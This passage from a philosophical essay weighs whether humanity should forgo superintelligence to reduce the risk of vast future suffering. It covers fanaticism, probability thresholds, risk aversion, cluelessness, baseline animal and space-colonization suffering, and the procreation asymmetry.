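The same problem arises for suffering. Suppose someone faces a certain year of misery and is offered a series of exchanges, each of which makes the misery ten times longer and 0.1% less likely. Each exchange seems to make things worse. If each one does, then the certain year of misery is better than the gamble left after many exchanges, which would almost certainly involve no misery. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to accept, at some point, any increase in the length of the misery in return for a slightly lower chance of it. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially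 heavily against accepting such an exchange.

One way to justify limiting the weight of a small probability of vast suffering is to say that the badness of suffering has a limit, so that beyond some point more victims hardly make the world worse. But the badness of a new atrocity would then depend on how much suffering already exists in distant galaxies, even though nobody here can affect it. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson used a similar objection in 2022 to defend fanaticism. He argued that if we reject fanaticism, we may need to know what happened in ancient Egypt before we can decide whom to help today.

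Fanaticism also has consequences that are hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Similarly, a fanatic about suffering would worry about hell before superintelligence, because even a tiny probability of eternal torment for one person would outweigh any finite amount of suffering. Fanaticism is therefore poor support for forgoing superintelligence in particular.

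### Whether the probability is small enough to ignore

Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything less likely than about 1 in 10,000 as impossible, since that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed a far lower threshold, about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

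Baumann's 1 in 1,000 is above both thresholds. It is also high compared with risks that people already take seriously, such as catastrophic failures of an airliner, which aviation regulators expect designers to keep to around one in a billion flight hours. If Baumann is right, vast suffering is far too likely to count as a Pascal's mugging. But the decision depends on how much forgoing superintelligence would change the probability. If the chance would still be 9 in 10,000 without superintelligence, the difference is only 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold.

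Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose vast suffering could come about in 10,000 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Buffon would ignore each one, yet the chance that at least one happens is about 9.5%. The sensible course is to apply the threshold to vast suffering as a whole. Someone who considers only the risk of a reversed goal, which one forum participant estimated at about 1 in 30,000, might wrongly conclude that the total risk is negligible.

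But ignoring probabilities below a threshold can shrink the expected amount of suffering, even if it doesn't exclude the risk. If superintelligence brings a 1% chance of 1,000 units of suffering and a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^15 units, the first contributes 10 units to the expected total and the second contributes a million. Ignoring the one-in-a-billion chance leaves a real risk, but cuts the expected total by a factor of about 100,000.

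*Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) suggests ways to measure how far expected suffering is concentrated in the worst outcomes, such as asking whether the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of it. Even if they do, that doesn't justify focusing only on one terrible scenario, because the worst outcome may be one that nobody has thought of. People who reject fanaticism can instead follow Rozas's suggestion and prioritize suffering that is less extreme but more probable. The case for forgoing superintelligence then has to rely on the risk of that more probable suffering.

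Thresholds cause more difficulty for individual campaigners than for humanity as a whole. Suppose forgoing superintelligence would lower the probability of vast suffering by 1 in 1,000, and one extra campaigner has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing that about. The campaigner then lowers the probability by one in a billion. On Buffon's rule, neither this person nor anyone else in the same position should campaign, even if humanity ought to forgo superintelligence. Many safety researchers would also have to stop work under the rule, so it doesn't favour shaping superintelligence over banning it.

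### Whether vast happiness offsets vast suffering

If a small chance of vast suffering counts against building superintelligence, a small chance of vast happiness should count in favour. Let *h* be the probability of some enormous amount of happiness *V*, and *m* the probability of an equally enormous amount of suffering. Someone who holds the total view and gives the two equal weight can add them up to get

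(*h* − *m*) × *V*,

which is positive whenever happiness is the likelier of the two. On this view the reply works, and the argument for forgoing fails unless *m* is greater than *h*.

The reply doesn't work for people who accept the procreation asymmetry, since most of the happy beings would otherwise never exist. With a suffering weight above 1, it works only if *h* is larger than *m* by the same factor. Some people also doubt that the two extremes are equally achievable, because a utopia might need freedom, variety and real relationships, while a dystopia can repeat the same torment for ever. Others answer that future minds needn't share the human tendency to feel pain more strongly than pleasure.

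Even people who weigh happiness and suffering equally might reject the reply because they dislike risk. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems rational.

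Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for this by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. In place of a probability *x*, it uses *R*(*x*), where *R* describes a person's attitude to risk. If the only other possibility has a value of zero, the gamble above is worth

[*R*(*h*) − (1 − *R*(1 − *m*))] × *V*.

For someone with *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, seeing about 35 new species for certain is as good as an even chance of seeing 100. Pettigrew considers this only moderately cautious.

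He then assumes that humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion very happy years and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion equally miserable ones. Expected value favours preventing extinction, because the happy future is 100 times as likely. But at this level of caution the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one, so an early and painless extinction ranks higher. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with his initial moral assumptions, and leaves the question open.

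His probabilities are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. The table applies the same formula to other cases and shows how likely vast suffering must be to cancel out an equally vast amount of happiness.

| Chance of vast happiness | Chance of vast suffering that cancels it, by expected value | The same with *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.1% |
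| 1% | 1% | 0.07% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.000002% |

Moderate caution matters far more if a wonderful future is unlikely than if it is likely. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of going wonderfully would have to put the chance of vast suffering at 25% before moderate caution counted against building it. For someone who shares MIRI's pessimism about alignment, a few percent or less might be enough.

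It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Pettigrew describes eight roped climbers below a dangerous slope, where a fall by the leader would badly injure everyone. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone making a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. If he is right, an AI developer who enjoys taking risks shouldn't rely on their own attitude to risk when deciding for everyone else.

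### When nobody can tell which choice causes more suffering

All of these calculations assume that people can at least tell whether building superintelligence makes vast suffering more or less likely. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this kind of uncertainty about the effects of our actions in a 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*. Helping someone across the road delays a few cars, which may change who meets whom and eventually who is born. One of those people might be a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to be born if nobody helps, so Greaves thinks we can let such possibilities cancel out.

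She is more worried about cases where we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Forgoing superintelligence is such a case. It would prevent conflict between superintelligent systems, and it would prevent a near miss. But enforcing that choice for centuries might require a world government that later became tyrannical, and humans might spread factory farms through space with no superintelligence to stop them. These reasons are too different to cancel out neatly.

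Mogensen developed the problem in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He suggests that when the evidence is this poor, a reasonable person may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. We can then say that one option is better only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. He argues that people who care equally about everyone, whenever they live, may be unable to say even that preventing deaths from malaria does more good than granting wishes to seriously ill children.

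Suppose a person can only narrow the expected amount of vast suffering to between 1 and 1,000 units with superintelligence and between 0.1 and 100 units without it. If any combination is possible, forgoing superintelligence could prevent as much as 999.9 units or add as much as 99, so this person can't use expected value to decide whether to forgo it or build it. Someone who wants to build it for the sake of 10^30 happy lives has the same difficulty if *h* − *m* could be anywhere between −1% and 10%, because the expected result could then be an immense loss or an immense gain.

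Tomasik gave a 52% probability that human control of AGI would mean less suffering, and a person who always maximizes expected value might have to act on a guess that weak. In essays published in 2025, DiGiovanni argues against relying on such guesses. He thinks any precise figure for the long-run effects of our actions would be arbitrary, because we are unaware of many things that could happen and have only a vague idea of others. The ancient Greeks, in an example from Rozas, couldn't have conceived of nuclear war, so a Greek estimating whether studying physics would do more good than harm would have left out one of the most important considerations. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to help everyone impartially may have no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

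Some people respond by setting aside the effects they are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. For superintelligence, that would leave the diseases it might cure and the danger that it would kill people now alive. Neither vast suffering nor vast happiness in the distant future would affect the decision.

A better answer for defenders of forgoing superintelligence is that people can be very unsure of two quantities and still know which is larger. Nobody knows how many beings will ever exist, but a larger number could mean more suffering with or without superintelligence. Suppose the expected amount of vast suffering is always ten times as high with superintelligence, whatever the other assumptions. Forgoing superintelligence would then reduce expected suffering even if the amounts were uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Defenders who use this answer need good reason to think that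 a world without superintelligence would contain less vast suffering, but they don't need a precise probability of it.

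## How much suffering would remain without superintelligence

Without superintelligence, animals would still starve and factory farms would still exist, and our descendants might take both into space. Anyone who argues for forgoing superintelligence has to subtract the suffering that would happen anyway. The earlier inequality divides this into vast suffering (*p₀S₀*) and the ordinary suffering that a superintelligence would relieve (*R*).

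### Wild animals

Wild animals can go on suffering on Earth for as long as plants can feed them. As the Sun brightens, the weathering of rocks removes carbon dioxide from the air, and scientists used to expect most land plants to run short of it in about a billion years. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, calculate that land plants could last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years before the heat kills them. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that complex life on land will very likely last more than a billion years. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) estimates a limit of about 1.8 billion years, which evolution or technology might extend.

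Animals have existed for about 600 million years. If their numbers stay roughly constant, the time left would contain two to three times as much wild-animal suffering as Earth's whole past. Though enormous, that amount falls short of the absolute definition of a suffering risk, which requires suffering to vastly exceed everything so far. Heat would probably reduce animal numbers well before the last plants died, so the estimate is more likely too high than too low.

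Most of the uncertainty concerns insects. Live Science estimates that about 130 billion mammals, up to 428 billion birds, 3.5 trillion fish and 10^19 insects are alive now. Faunalytics puts wild fish at 10 trillion, but the difference hardly matters here, because insects outnumber fish by about three million to one on the Live Science figures. Insects therefore account for most of the suffering unless an average insect suffers less than a three-millionth as much as an average fish. In *How many wild animals are there?*, Tomasik (2019) thinks wild invertebrates probably dominate the total. Someone who is sure that insects feel nothing can count fish instead. If 3.5 trillion fish were alive at any given time over 600 million years, fish have lived about 2 × 10^21 years in total.

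Some people think wild animals' lives contain more pleasure than suffering. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that the evidence for this is weak and that most sentient wild animals die young, often from hunger, parasites or injury. This dispute matters a great deal on the total view but much less on strict negative utilitarianism.

### Farmed animals and people

According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Why Wild Animals?*, farmers kill 83.3 billion land animals and 124 billion fish for food each year, or about 26 animals for every person alive. Far fewer farmed land animals are alive at any one time, because most chickens live only for weeks. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there?* puts the number of livestock in 2007 at roughly 24 billion. If farmed fish live for about a year, something like 10^11 farmed animals are alive at any moment.

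The amount of suffering that farming adds depends mainly on how long farming lasts. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Ben West that people who rely on cruel practices are generally "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory-farmed meat if companies could grow meat from cells more cheaply. Developing such meat wouldn't require superintelligence. But West also accepts that the pursuit of efficiency could produce new kinds of suffering.

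Human misery involves far fewer individuals. Sotala and Gloor cite a 2017 figure of 795 million people going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. Outsiders may overestimate how unhappy poor people are. In one study, people in the slums of Calcutta were satisfied with many parts of their lives. However, the researchers mainly measured life satisfaction, and a person can be satisfied with life while feeling a lot of pain.

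The table shows how many years each group would live in the next billion years if its numbers stayed the same.

| Group | Alive now | Years lived in the next billion years | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 10^19 | 10^28 | Whether they feel anything |
| Wild fish | 3.5–10 × 10^12 | 3.5–10 × 10^21 | How bad their lives are |
| Mammals and birds | up to 6 × 10^11 | up to 6 × 10^20 | How bad their lives are |
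| Farmed animals | about 10^11 | about 10^20 | How long farming lasts |
| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^18 | Future population and living conditions |

### Settling space

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the philosopher Torres's 2018 argument that settling space would expose humanity to catastrophic wars. Thomas Hobbes thought that without a powerful state, people would attack one another out of greed, fear or a desire for a fearsome reputation. Torres thinks no state could govern interstellar colonies. Messages would take too long, the colonists might evolve into species that didn't understand one another, and their weapons might be too destructive for deterrence to work. Torres therefore considers every second of delay in settling space immensely desirable.

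The blog concludes instead that distant colonies would have little to fight about, because they would share no resources and rarely communicate, and that people crowded together on Earth may be in more danger. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, adds that an invasion fleet would face long delays and that the defenders could destroy whatever it came to take, while billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. He calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would need more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release, and would take at least ten million years to work.

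These objections make interstellar war look unlikely. War within the Solar System is more plausible, but messages there take only minutes or hours, so a common government could function. A war that killed everyone quickly would also cause less suffering than a peaceful civilization that kept factory farms for millions of years.

If a trillion people settled the Solar System and ate as many animals per head as people do today, they would kill about 2.6 × 10^19 animals in a million years. Even if each animal lived for a year, their lives would total only about 1% of the years that fish have already lived on Earth. If people instead settled 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, with Bostrom's figure of 10^10 people at each, they would kill 2.6 × 10^22 animals every year at the same rate of consumption. Even if each of those animals lived for only a month, the animals killed in one year would have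 lived about as many years in total as all the fish in Earth's history.

People can probably settle parts of the Solar System without superintelligence. Baumann (2020) doesn't regard small colonies as suffering risks, but thinks large-scale expansion might lead to one. He expects economic and technical limits to still matter even with advanced AI. Travel between stars is much harder, and today's fastest probes would take tens of thousands of years to reach the nearest one. But if people forgo superintelligence forever, they still have plenty of time. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, a small part of the time left on Earth.

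### Sending life to other planets

Seeding a planet with microbes, known as directed panspermia, is much easier than sending people. Soryl and Sandberg think humans could soon attempt it (*To seed or not to seed*, 2025). Some people would welcome this because they value life for its own sake, or want it to survive a disaster on Earth. But if sentient animals evolved, they could suffer on an astronomical scale. The philosopher Gary O'Brien argued in 2021 that seeding would probably be bad for these animals, because natural selection favours scarcity and conflict wherever it operates. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that pain may be unusually good at steering animals away from danger, so evolution would probably produce it again.

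A thousand planets with histories like Earth's would contain a thousand times Earth's suffering. If animals evolved on only 1% of seeded planets, someone would have to seed 100,000 planets to get that result. The true percentage could be far lower, since animals took about three billion years to evolve from microbes on Earth. Graham and colleagues suggest that the evolution of intelligent life may have required fewer improbable steps than scientists had estimated. If so, complex life would be somewhat more likely to evolve on a seeded planet.

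Terraforming a planet so that large animals could live there immediately would avoid the long wait. Tomasik expects terraforming to take at least thousands of years, and human-level digital intelligence to take at most a few hundred. He thinks terraforming may therefore never matter much, since digital minds don't need habitable planets. That reasoning fails if humanity permanently forgoes advanced AI, because there would then be enough time to terraform.

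Soryl and Sandberg want a moratorium on directed panspermia, the deliberate spreading of life to other planets, until people can predict its long-term results. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, warns that people can't wait too long. A society that forwent superintelligence to prevent vast suffering would have the same reason to support this moratorium. Stopping the probes that carry life might be hard, because one wealthy group could launch them and nobody could call them back.

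### Weaker AI and lasting tyranny

Vast numbers of digital minds could suffer without any of them being superintelligent. Sotala and Gloor mention uploads, which are copies of human brains that run on computers, and suggest that employers might keep them anxious in order to compete. They also mention online games full of conscious characters who exist only for players to hurt.

Suffering could reach an astronomical scale without anyone leaving Earth. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If computers became as efficient as brains, 1% of that sunlight could run nearly 10^14 human-like minds. Over a billion years, those minds would together live about 40 times as many years as all fish have lived so far, and a human-like mind may be able to suffer far more than a fish.

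A society that had forgone superintelligence might not allow trillions of uploads as capable as the best human experts, since together they could outperform humanity at almost everything, which would defeat the purpose. But game characters needn't be clever to suffer, so ruling them out would also require something like Beckers's ban on conscious AI.

Weaker AI might also help a dictatorship last. No modern totalitarian state has survived a century. An AI that watched everyone and replaced the soldiers who might refuse orders would remove some of the usual causes of collapse, and it would not need to be superintelligent. If eight billion people lived under such a regime at any time for a million years, their combined years of life would be about 2,500 times those of all humans so far. That is less than a 200,000th of the combined years that fish have lived, so someone who counts animal suffering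 might not consider the regime's cruelty to humans alone a suffering risk.

Ćirković thinks efforts to prevent conflict by suppressing human diversity could make such a regime more likely. He points out that many of history's worst atrocities, including the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. Controls strong enough to keep humanity on Earth might carry a similar danger.

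### Superintelligence as a cure

Many of these dangers arise because nobody can prevent them. Employers make uploads miserable because their competitors do, and one colony can seed planets or torture digital minds whatever its neighbours think. Sotala and Gloor give a simpler example. Almost everyone would gain if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first.

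They argue that a superintelligence could solve such problems by becoming a "singleton", a single decision-making agency with no rival. A world government, or a world in which everyone came to share the same values, could in principle do the same, but they don't expect either soon. A humane singleton could forbid cruel simulations, prevent wars, and stop competition from forcing people to abandon their values. They don't discuss ending the suffering of wild animals on Earth, but a singleton with detailed control of ecosystems might be able to do that too, for instance by preventing disease and limiting births so that fewer animals starved.

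Whether a superintelligence would reduce this suffering depends on its goals. Sotala and Gloor expect a well-aligned one to try to prevent suffering outcomes, because most humans would want it to. That is plausible for wars and torture, but less so for the suffering of wild animals, since many people would rather leave nature alone. Ćirković considers it possible that every realistic singleton, meaning a single power that rules the world, would be repugnant, because it can take away everyone's freedom.

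Superintelligence is therefore less of a cure than one might expect from its power. If it has a 30% chance of ending most of Earth's remaining suffering, someone who defends forgoing it has to count 30% of that suffering in *R*, minus whatever people would have relieved without it. With narrower AI and a billion years, they might relieve a great deal. An indifferent superintelligence that covered Earth with factories would also end wild-animal suffering, by killing the animals. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering would have to count that in its favour, but most people wouldn't call it a cure.

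### Suffering on other planets

Only an advanced civilization could help animals on distant planets, if there are any. A participant in the forum thread *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"?* wouldn't be surprised if "s-risks by omission", in which humanity fails to stop vast suffering that already exists, turned out to matter a lot. The philosopher David Pearce called attempts to relieve such suffering "cosmic rescue missions".

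Tomasik gives several reasons to doubt that expanding into space would reduce total suffering by helping animals on other planets. Nobody has found life elsewhere, and any that exists may be mostly bacteria and plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might object to the cost. Even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals, he thinks expansion would probably still add to the total, because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A civilization that captured most of a star's light for computing could therefore run so many minds that even a very low rate of suffering among them would outweigh the suffering it had relieved on the planet.

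There is also a chance that if humans don't settle the galaxy, aliens will. Ćirković thinks people worried about suffering should oppose leaving it to them, since aliens might inflict more suffering than humans would. Tomasik tests this idea with some invented numbers. Suppose colonization causes one unit of suffering if aliens carry it out, but only half a unit if humans do so according to humane values. If humans have an even chance of losing control to a rogue AI or to competition, which would make their expansion as bad as an alien one, the expected amount is

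0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units.

Human expansion is then better only if aliens have more than a 75% chance of settling the same region. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. He adds that humans might create more minds like their own, which may be more likely to suffer. This casts doubt on the case for human expansion, but it doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence, because slower human expansion might also keep aliens out.

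### Staying on Earth or spreading anyway

If humanity stays on Earth and never creates vast numbers of digital minds, the remaining suffering is at most about three times all the suffering so far. The case for forgoing superintelligence then looks strong to someone trying to minimize suffering. Suppose a superintelligence would end all of Earth's remaining suffering if it went well, and would cause a thousand times Earth's past suffering if it went badly. Forgoing it would mean less expected suffering if the chance of the bad outcome was above about 0.3%. If the bad outcome were a million times Earth's past suffering, the threshold would be about 0.0003%. Baumann's lower limit of 1 in 1,000 for suffering risks lies between these thresholds, so at that probability, which choice means less expected suffering depends on how bad the outcome would be.

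Forgoing superintelligence has less of an advantage if people spread through the galaxy anyway. The next table shows by how many percentage points forgoing it would lower the probability of vast suffering, assuming a 4% chance with superintelligence and the same amount of suffering if things go wrong without it. All of the inputs are invented.

| Chance that people spread anyway | 2% risk if they do | 4% risk if they do | 8% risk if they do |
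|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |

The last column applies to someone who agrees with Sotala and Gloor that a superintelligence could restrain competition and cruelty, and who thinks it probably would. In the bottom right cell, forgoing superintelligence makes vast suffering more likely.

Assuming equal amounts of suffering with and without superintelligence is probably too pessimistic about expansion without it. Bostrom estimated 10^10 biological people per star, while Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 10^25 for minds that run on computers. If people spread through the galaxy but kept their biological bodies, even widespread misery would be tiny compared with what such computers could contain. The amounts would be similar only if people who had given up superintelligence still learned to build digital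 minds on that scale, and it's doubtful that they could.

The baseline also affects how much humanity would lose by forgoing superintelligence. Defenders of forgoing it can argue that little would be lost because people would eventually settle the galaxy anyway, or that little vast suffering would remain because people would stay on Earth, but they can't rely fully on both claims. The closer people could come to building a great civilization without superintelligence, the more of that civilization's dangers they would face.

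## Whether happy lives that never begin are a loss

If humanity forgoes superintelligence, 10^30 happy people might never exist. On the total view, their absence is an enormous loss. Many people think it is no loss, because someone who never exists doesn't miss out on anything. If they are right, *G*, the expected good that humanity would give up, shrinks to the benefits for people who will exist anyway, such as longer lives for those alive today. The condition for forgoing, *k*(*pS* − *p₀S₀*) > *G*, is then much easier to meet.

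### The strong and weak forms of the asymmetry

Suppose a couple know that any child they had would live in constant agony. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to have the child. If the child would be happy, most people think the couple are free to have it or not. The philosopher Jan Narveson first discussed this pair of judgements in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it "the Asymmetry" in 1981.

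*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the strong form of the procreation asymmetry. On this view, there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would not be worth living, but no reason to create a person just because their life would be worth living. The weak form allows some reason to create happy people, but that reason is much weaker than the reason not to create miserable people, and weaker than the reason to give an existing person an equal benefit.

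The idea that harm matters more than benefit can't fully explain the asymmetry. Making an existing person happy seems much more important than creating a happy person, even though both are benefits.

The philosopher John Broome argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years and admits that he is still drawn to it. He points out that when a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have descendants, whose combined well-being will usually far exceed their own. Yet nobody counts these descendants when deciding how much to spend on safer roads. On the total view, this leaves out most of the good that safer roads do.

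The weak form supports forgoing superintelligence much less than the strong form does. Even if a happy life that never begins counts for only a thousandth of its full value, losing 10^30 such lives is as bad as losing 10^27 at full value.

### Four defences of the strong form

The strong form faces two objections. Saving a drowning child gives the child more years of happy life, and creating a child gives it a whole happy life, so why do we have reason to do only the first? And if a possible child's misery counts against creating it, why doesn't its happiness count in favour?

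Frick answers by comparing having children to making promises. We have a reason not to make a promise we can't keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. Keeping a promise matters only because we made it to somebody. Similarly, he thinks a person's well-being matters because the person matters, so the reason to make someone happy depends on that person existing.

He expresses this as a conditional requirement that yields both halves of the asymmetry: if we create a person, we should make sure that their life is worth living. We can meet it by creating someone and giving them a good life, or by creating nobody, so an empty planet doesn't violate it. But if a person's life is bound to be miserable, we can meet it only by not creating them.

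Critics have attacked several steps of this argument. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick confuses two distinctions when he contrasts caring about people with caring about states of affairs. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies fail, and that people can act for others' sake and still have a reason to create happy lives. The comparison with promises seems weak in one respect, because keeping a promise may leave someone no better off than if we had never made it, whereas Frick accepts that a happy life is good for the person who lives it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticize his account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

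A different defence rests on whether any particular individual could complain about what we did. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 happy years. If we don't press it, there is no Eve to complain. Pressing another button would create Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years and would have a complaint against whoever pressed it. Pummer acknowledges the objection that this only relocates the asymmetry, since it counts complaints against an act but doesn't count gratitude as a reason that could make an act required. He replies that many people find this a compelling way to think about wrongness. Anyone who doesn't will probably see no added support for the asymmetry.

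In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige argues that having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. Suppose a host makes a guest thirsty with salty food and then brings a glass of water. Setting aside the pleasure of drinking, the host seems to have done the guest no favour. If everything good in life consists in satisfying preferences, then even a life with every preference satisfied is only as good as no life, and a life with any frustrated preferences is worse.

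David Benatar, the best-known philosophical defender of the view that it is wrong to have children, thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and no disadvantage. On either Fehige's or Benatar's view, it would be no loss if happy lives never began because humanity had forgone superintelligence, but it would also be no loss if they never began because humanity had gone extinct.

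### Three futures under different views

The table compares three simplified futures. In the first, humanity forgoes superintelligence, and another 10^17 people live on Earth, each with a well-being of +5. In the second, superintelligence leads to 10^30 happy lives at +10. In the third, it leads to 10^30 miserable lives at −10. People alive today do equally well in all three.

The last column gives the chance of the miserable future above which forgoing superintelligence has the higher expected value, assuming that building it leads to either the happy future or the miserable one. All the numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the misery that would occur without superintelligence.

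| View | Ranking, best first | Chance of misery above which forgoing is better |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Happy, none built, miserable | 50% |
| Weak asymmetry, with created happiness counting one-tenth | Happy, none built, miserable | 9.1% |
| Strong asymmetry | Happy and none built tie, then miserable | Any chance at all |
| Strict person-affecting view, counting only people alive today | All three tie | None |
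| Critical-level view, level +2 | Happy, none built, miserable | 40% |
| Critical-level view, level +12 | None built, happy, miserable | Forgoing is better even at 0% |
| Antifrustrationism | None built, happy, miserable | Forgoing is better even at 0% |

On a critical-level view, creating a person makes the world better only if their well-being is above a fixed level. Suppose happy lives have a well-being of +10 and miserable ones −10. If the level is +2, each happy life adds 8 and each miserable one subtracts 12, so forgoing superintelligence is better when the chance of misery, *p*, is high enough that 12*p* > 8(1 − *p*), which means above 40%. If the level is +12, even the happy lives make the world worse.

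Under antifrustrationism, the happy future is worse than the one without superintelligence because some of the happy people's preferences will be frustrated. The happy future has ten trillion times as many people, so it would be better only if each of them had less than a ten-trillionth as much frustration as an ordinary person.

Among created lives, the weak asymmetry has the same effect as counting suffering ten times as much as happiness. If created happiness counted only one-thousandth, the threshold probability of vast suffering would fall to about 0.1%, which is Baumann's lower limit for the probability of suffering risks. The weak asymmetry can therefore support forgoing superintelligence only if the probability of vast suffering is above the threshold.

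### Why ignoring future people doesn't help

The strict person-affecting view does not support forgoing superintelligence. A common response to Bostrom's argument about future lives is that morality concerns real people, and that the 10^30 happy people are merely possible. The tormented digital minds are merely possible too, so anyone who leaves all created lives out of the calculation must also leave out these victims.

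On a strict person-affecting view, *G* and *S* in the inequality include only what happens to people alive today. *G* might still be large, because superintelligence could lengthen their lives, but *S* would shrink to a small fraction of its size. This view therefore weakens the case for forgoing superintelligence. Only an asymmetric view leaves out future happy beings while still counting future miserable ones.

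Frick criticizes David Heyd's strict theory, on which only the generation making a decision has moral standing. The theory implies that a couple would have no reason, for the child's sake, to avoid having a child who would live in agony. Few people would accept this implication once they saw it.

Another possibility is to count only those who actually live at some point, so that tormented minds count if we create them, while happy minds we never create have no claim. But Frick points out that this makes the right choice depend on what we end up doing. Suppose we must create either J, who will suffer for 25 years, or K, who will suffer for 50. If we create J, only J's suffering counts, so we should have created K. If we create K, only K's suffering counts, so we should have created J. The view would therefore give no useful guidance to someone choosing the less terrible of two AI systems.

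Ben Bradley discusses a theory that counts everybody's suffering but only the happiness of people who will exist whatever we do. He doesn't endorse it, but it is close to what a defender of forgoing superintelligence needs, because it counts the suffering of superintelligence's possible victims but not the happiness of people who would exist only if we built it. Its verdict also doesn't depend on which option we choose. Its main weakness is the non-identity problem, discussed below.

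### Whether happy lives can justify miserable ones

Almost any large population will include some miserable lives. If happy lives add no value, a future with one tormented being and 10^30 happy ones is worse than an empty universe. The same reasoning applies to humanity without superintelligence, because some people born over the next century will have terrible lives. It would therefore rule out having children as well as building superintelligence.

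Frick tries to avoid this result for suffering within a single life. He imagines a tennis professional who would be embarrassed to lose to an amateur but would gain no glory by winning. He will lose some points, but if he is sure to win the match, that is no reason to refuse it. The points he wins stop the lost points from being a reason to refuse, but they don't give him a reason to play. Similarly, the good things in a life can cancel the bad things without being a reason to create that life.

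It is harder to say whether one person's happiness can cancel another's misery. Thomas (2019) gives a simple case in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. Adam already exists, and we can either create no one else or create Eve and Cain, who will have good lives, and Abel, whose life will be slightly bad. Abel would have a complaint if we created him, and nobody would if we didn't, so it seems we should create no one. Thomas doesn't find this argument compelling. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. Eve and Cain's happiness doesn't require us to create them, but it might make it permissible to create all three.

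Pummer uses the same distinction. He thinks it is permissible to create billions of very happy people even if one slightly miserable person must exist as a side effect. He suspects this is true even if that person is Zeke, with his 60 years of suffering. But he doesn't think it is permissible to create Zeke for the sake of people whose lives are only just worth living, however many there are.

If Pummer is right, the strong asymmetry permits humanity to forgo superintelligence but often doesn't require it to. Nobody would have a duty to bring about Althaus and Gloor's future, in which there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, but doing so might not be wrong either. Daniel's universe, with only three times as much happiness as suffering, would be much harder to justify, though Pummer doesn't say where the limit lies. The absence of a duty to create happy lives is therefore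 not enough to show that building superintelligence is wrong. The happy lives would also have to be too few, or not happy enough, to justify the suffering.

On one view, a person's happiness can justify only their own suffering. Pummer rejects such a strict rule, but he accepts that happiness seems to justify suffering better when the same person experiences both. This matters for superintelligence because Knutsson's argument from consent relies on the sufferers and the beneficiaries being different beings.

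Frick considers a similar difficulty about having children. Suppose that one sperm in a thousand would produce a child with an incurable condition that makes its life miserable. The parents couldn't tell such a child that it once had a 99.9% chance of a good life, because the other 999 sperm would have produced different children. Frick thinks having children is still permissible, because forbidding it would place a heavy and certain burden on people who want a family, while the unlucky child's complaint should be weighted by the tiny chance that this child would exist and suffer.

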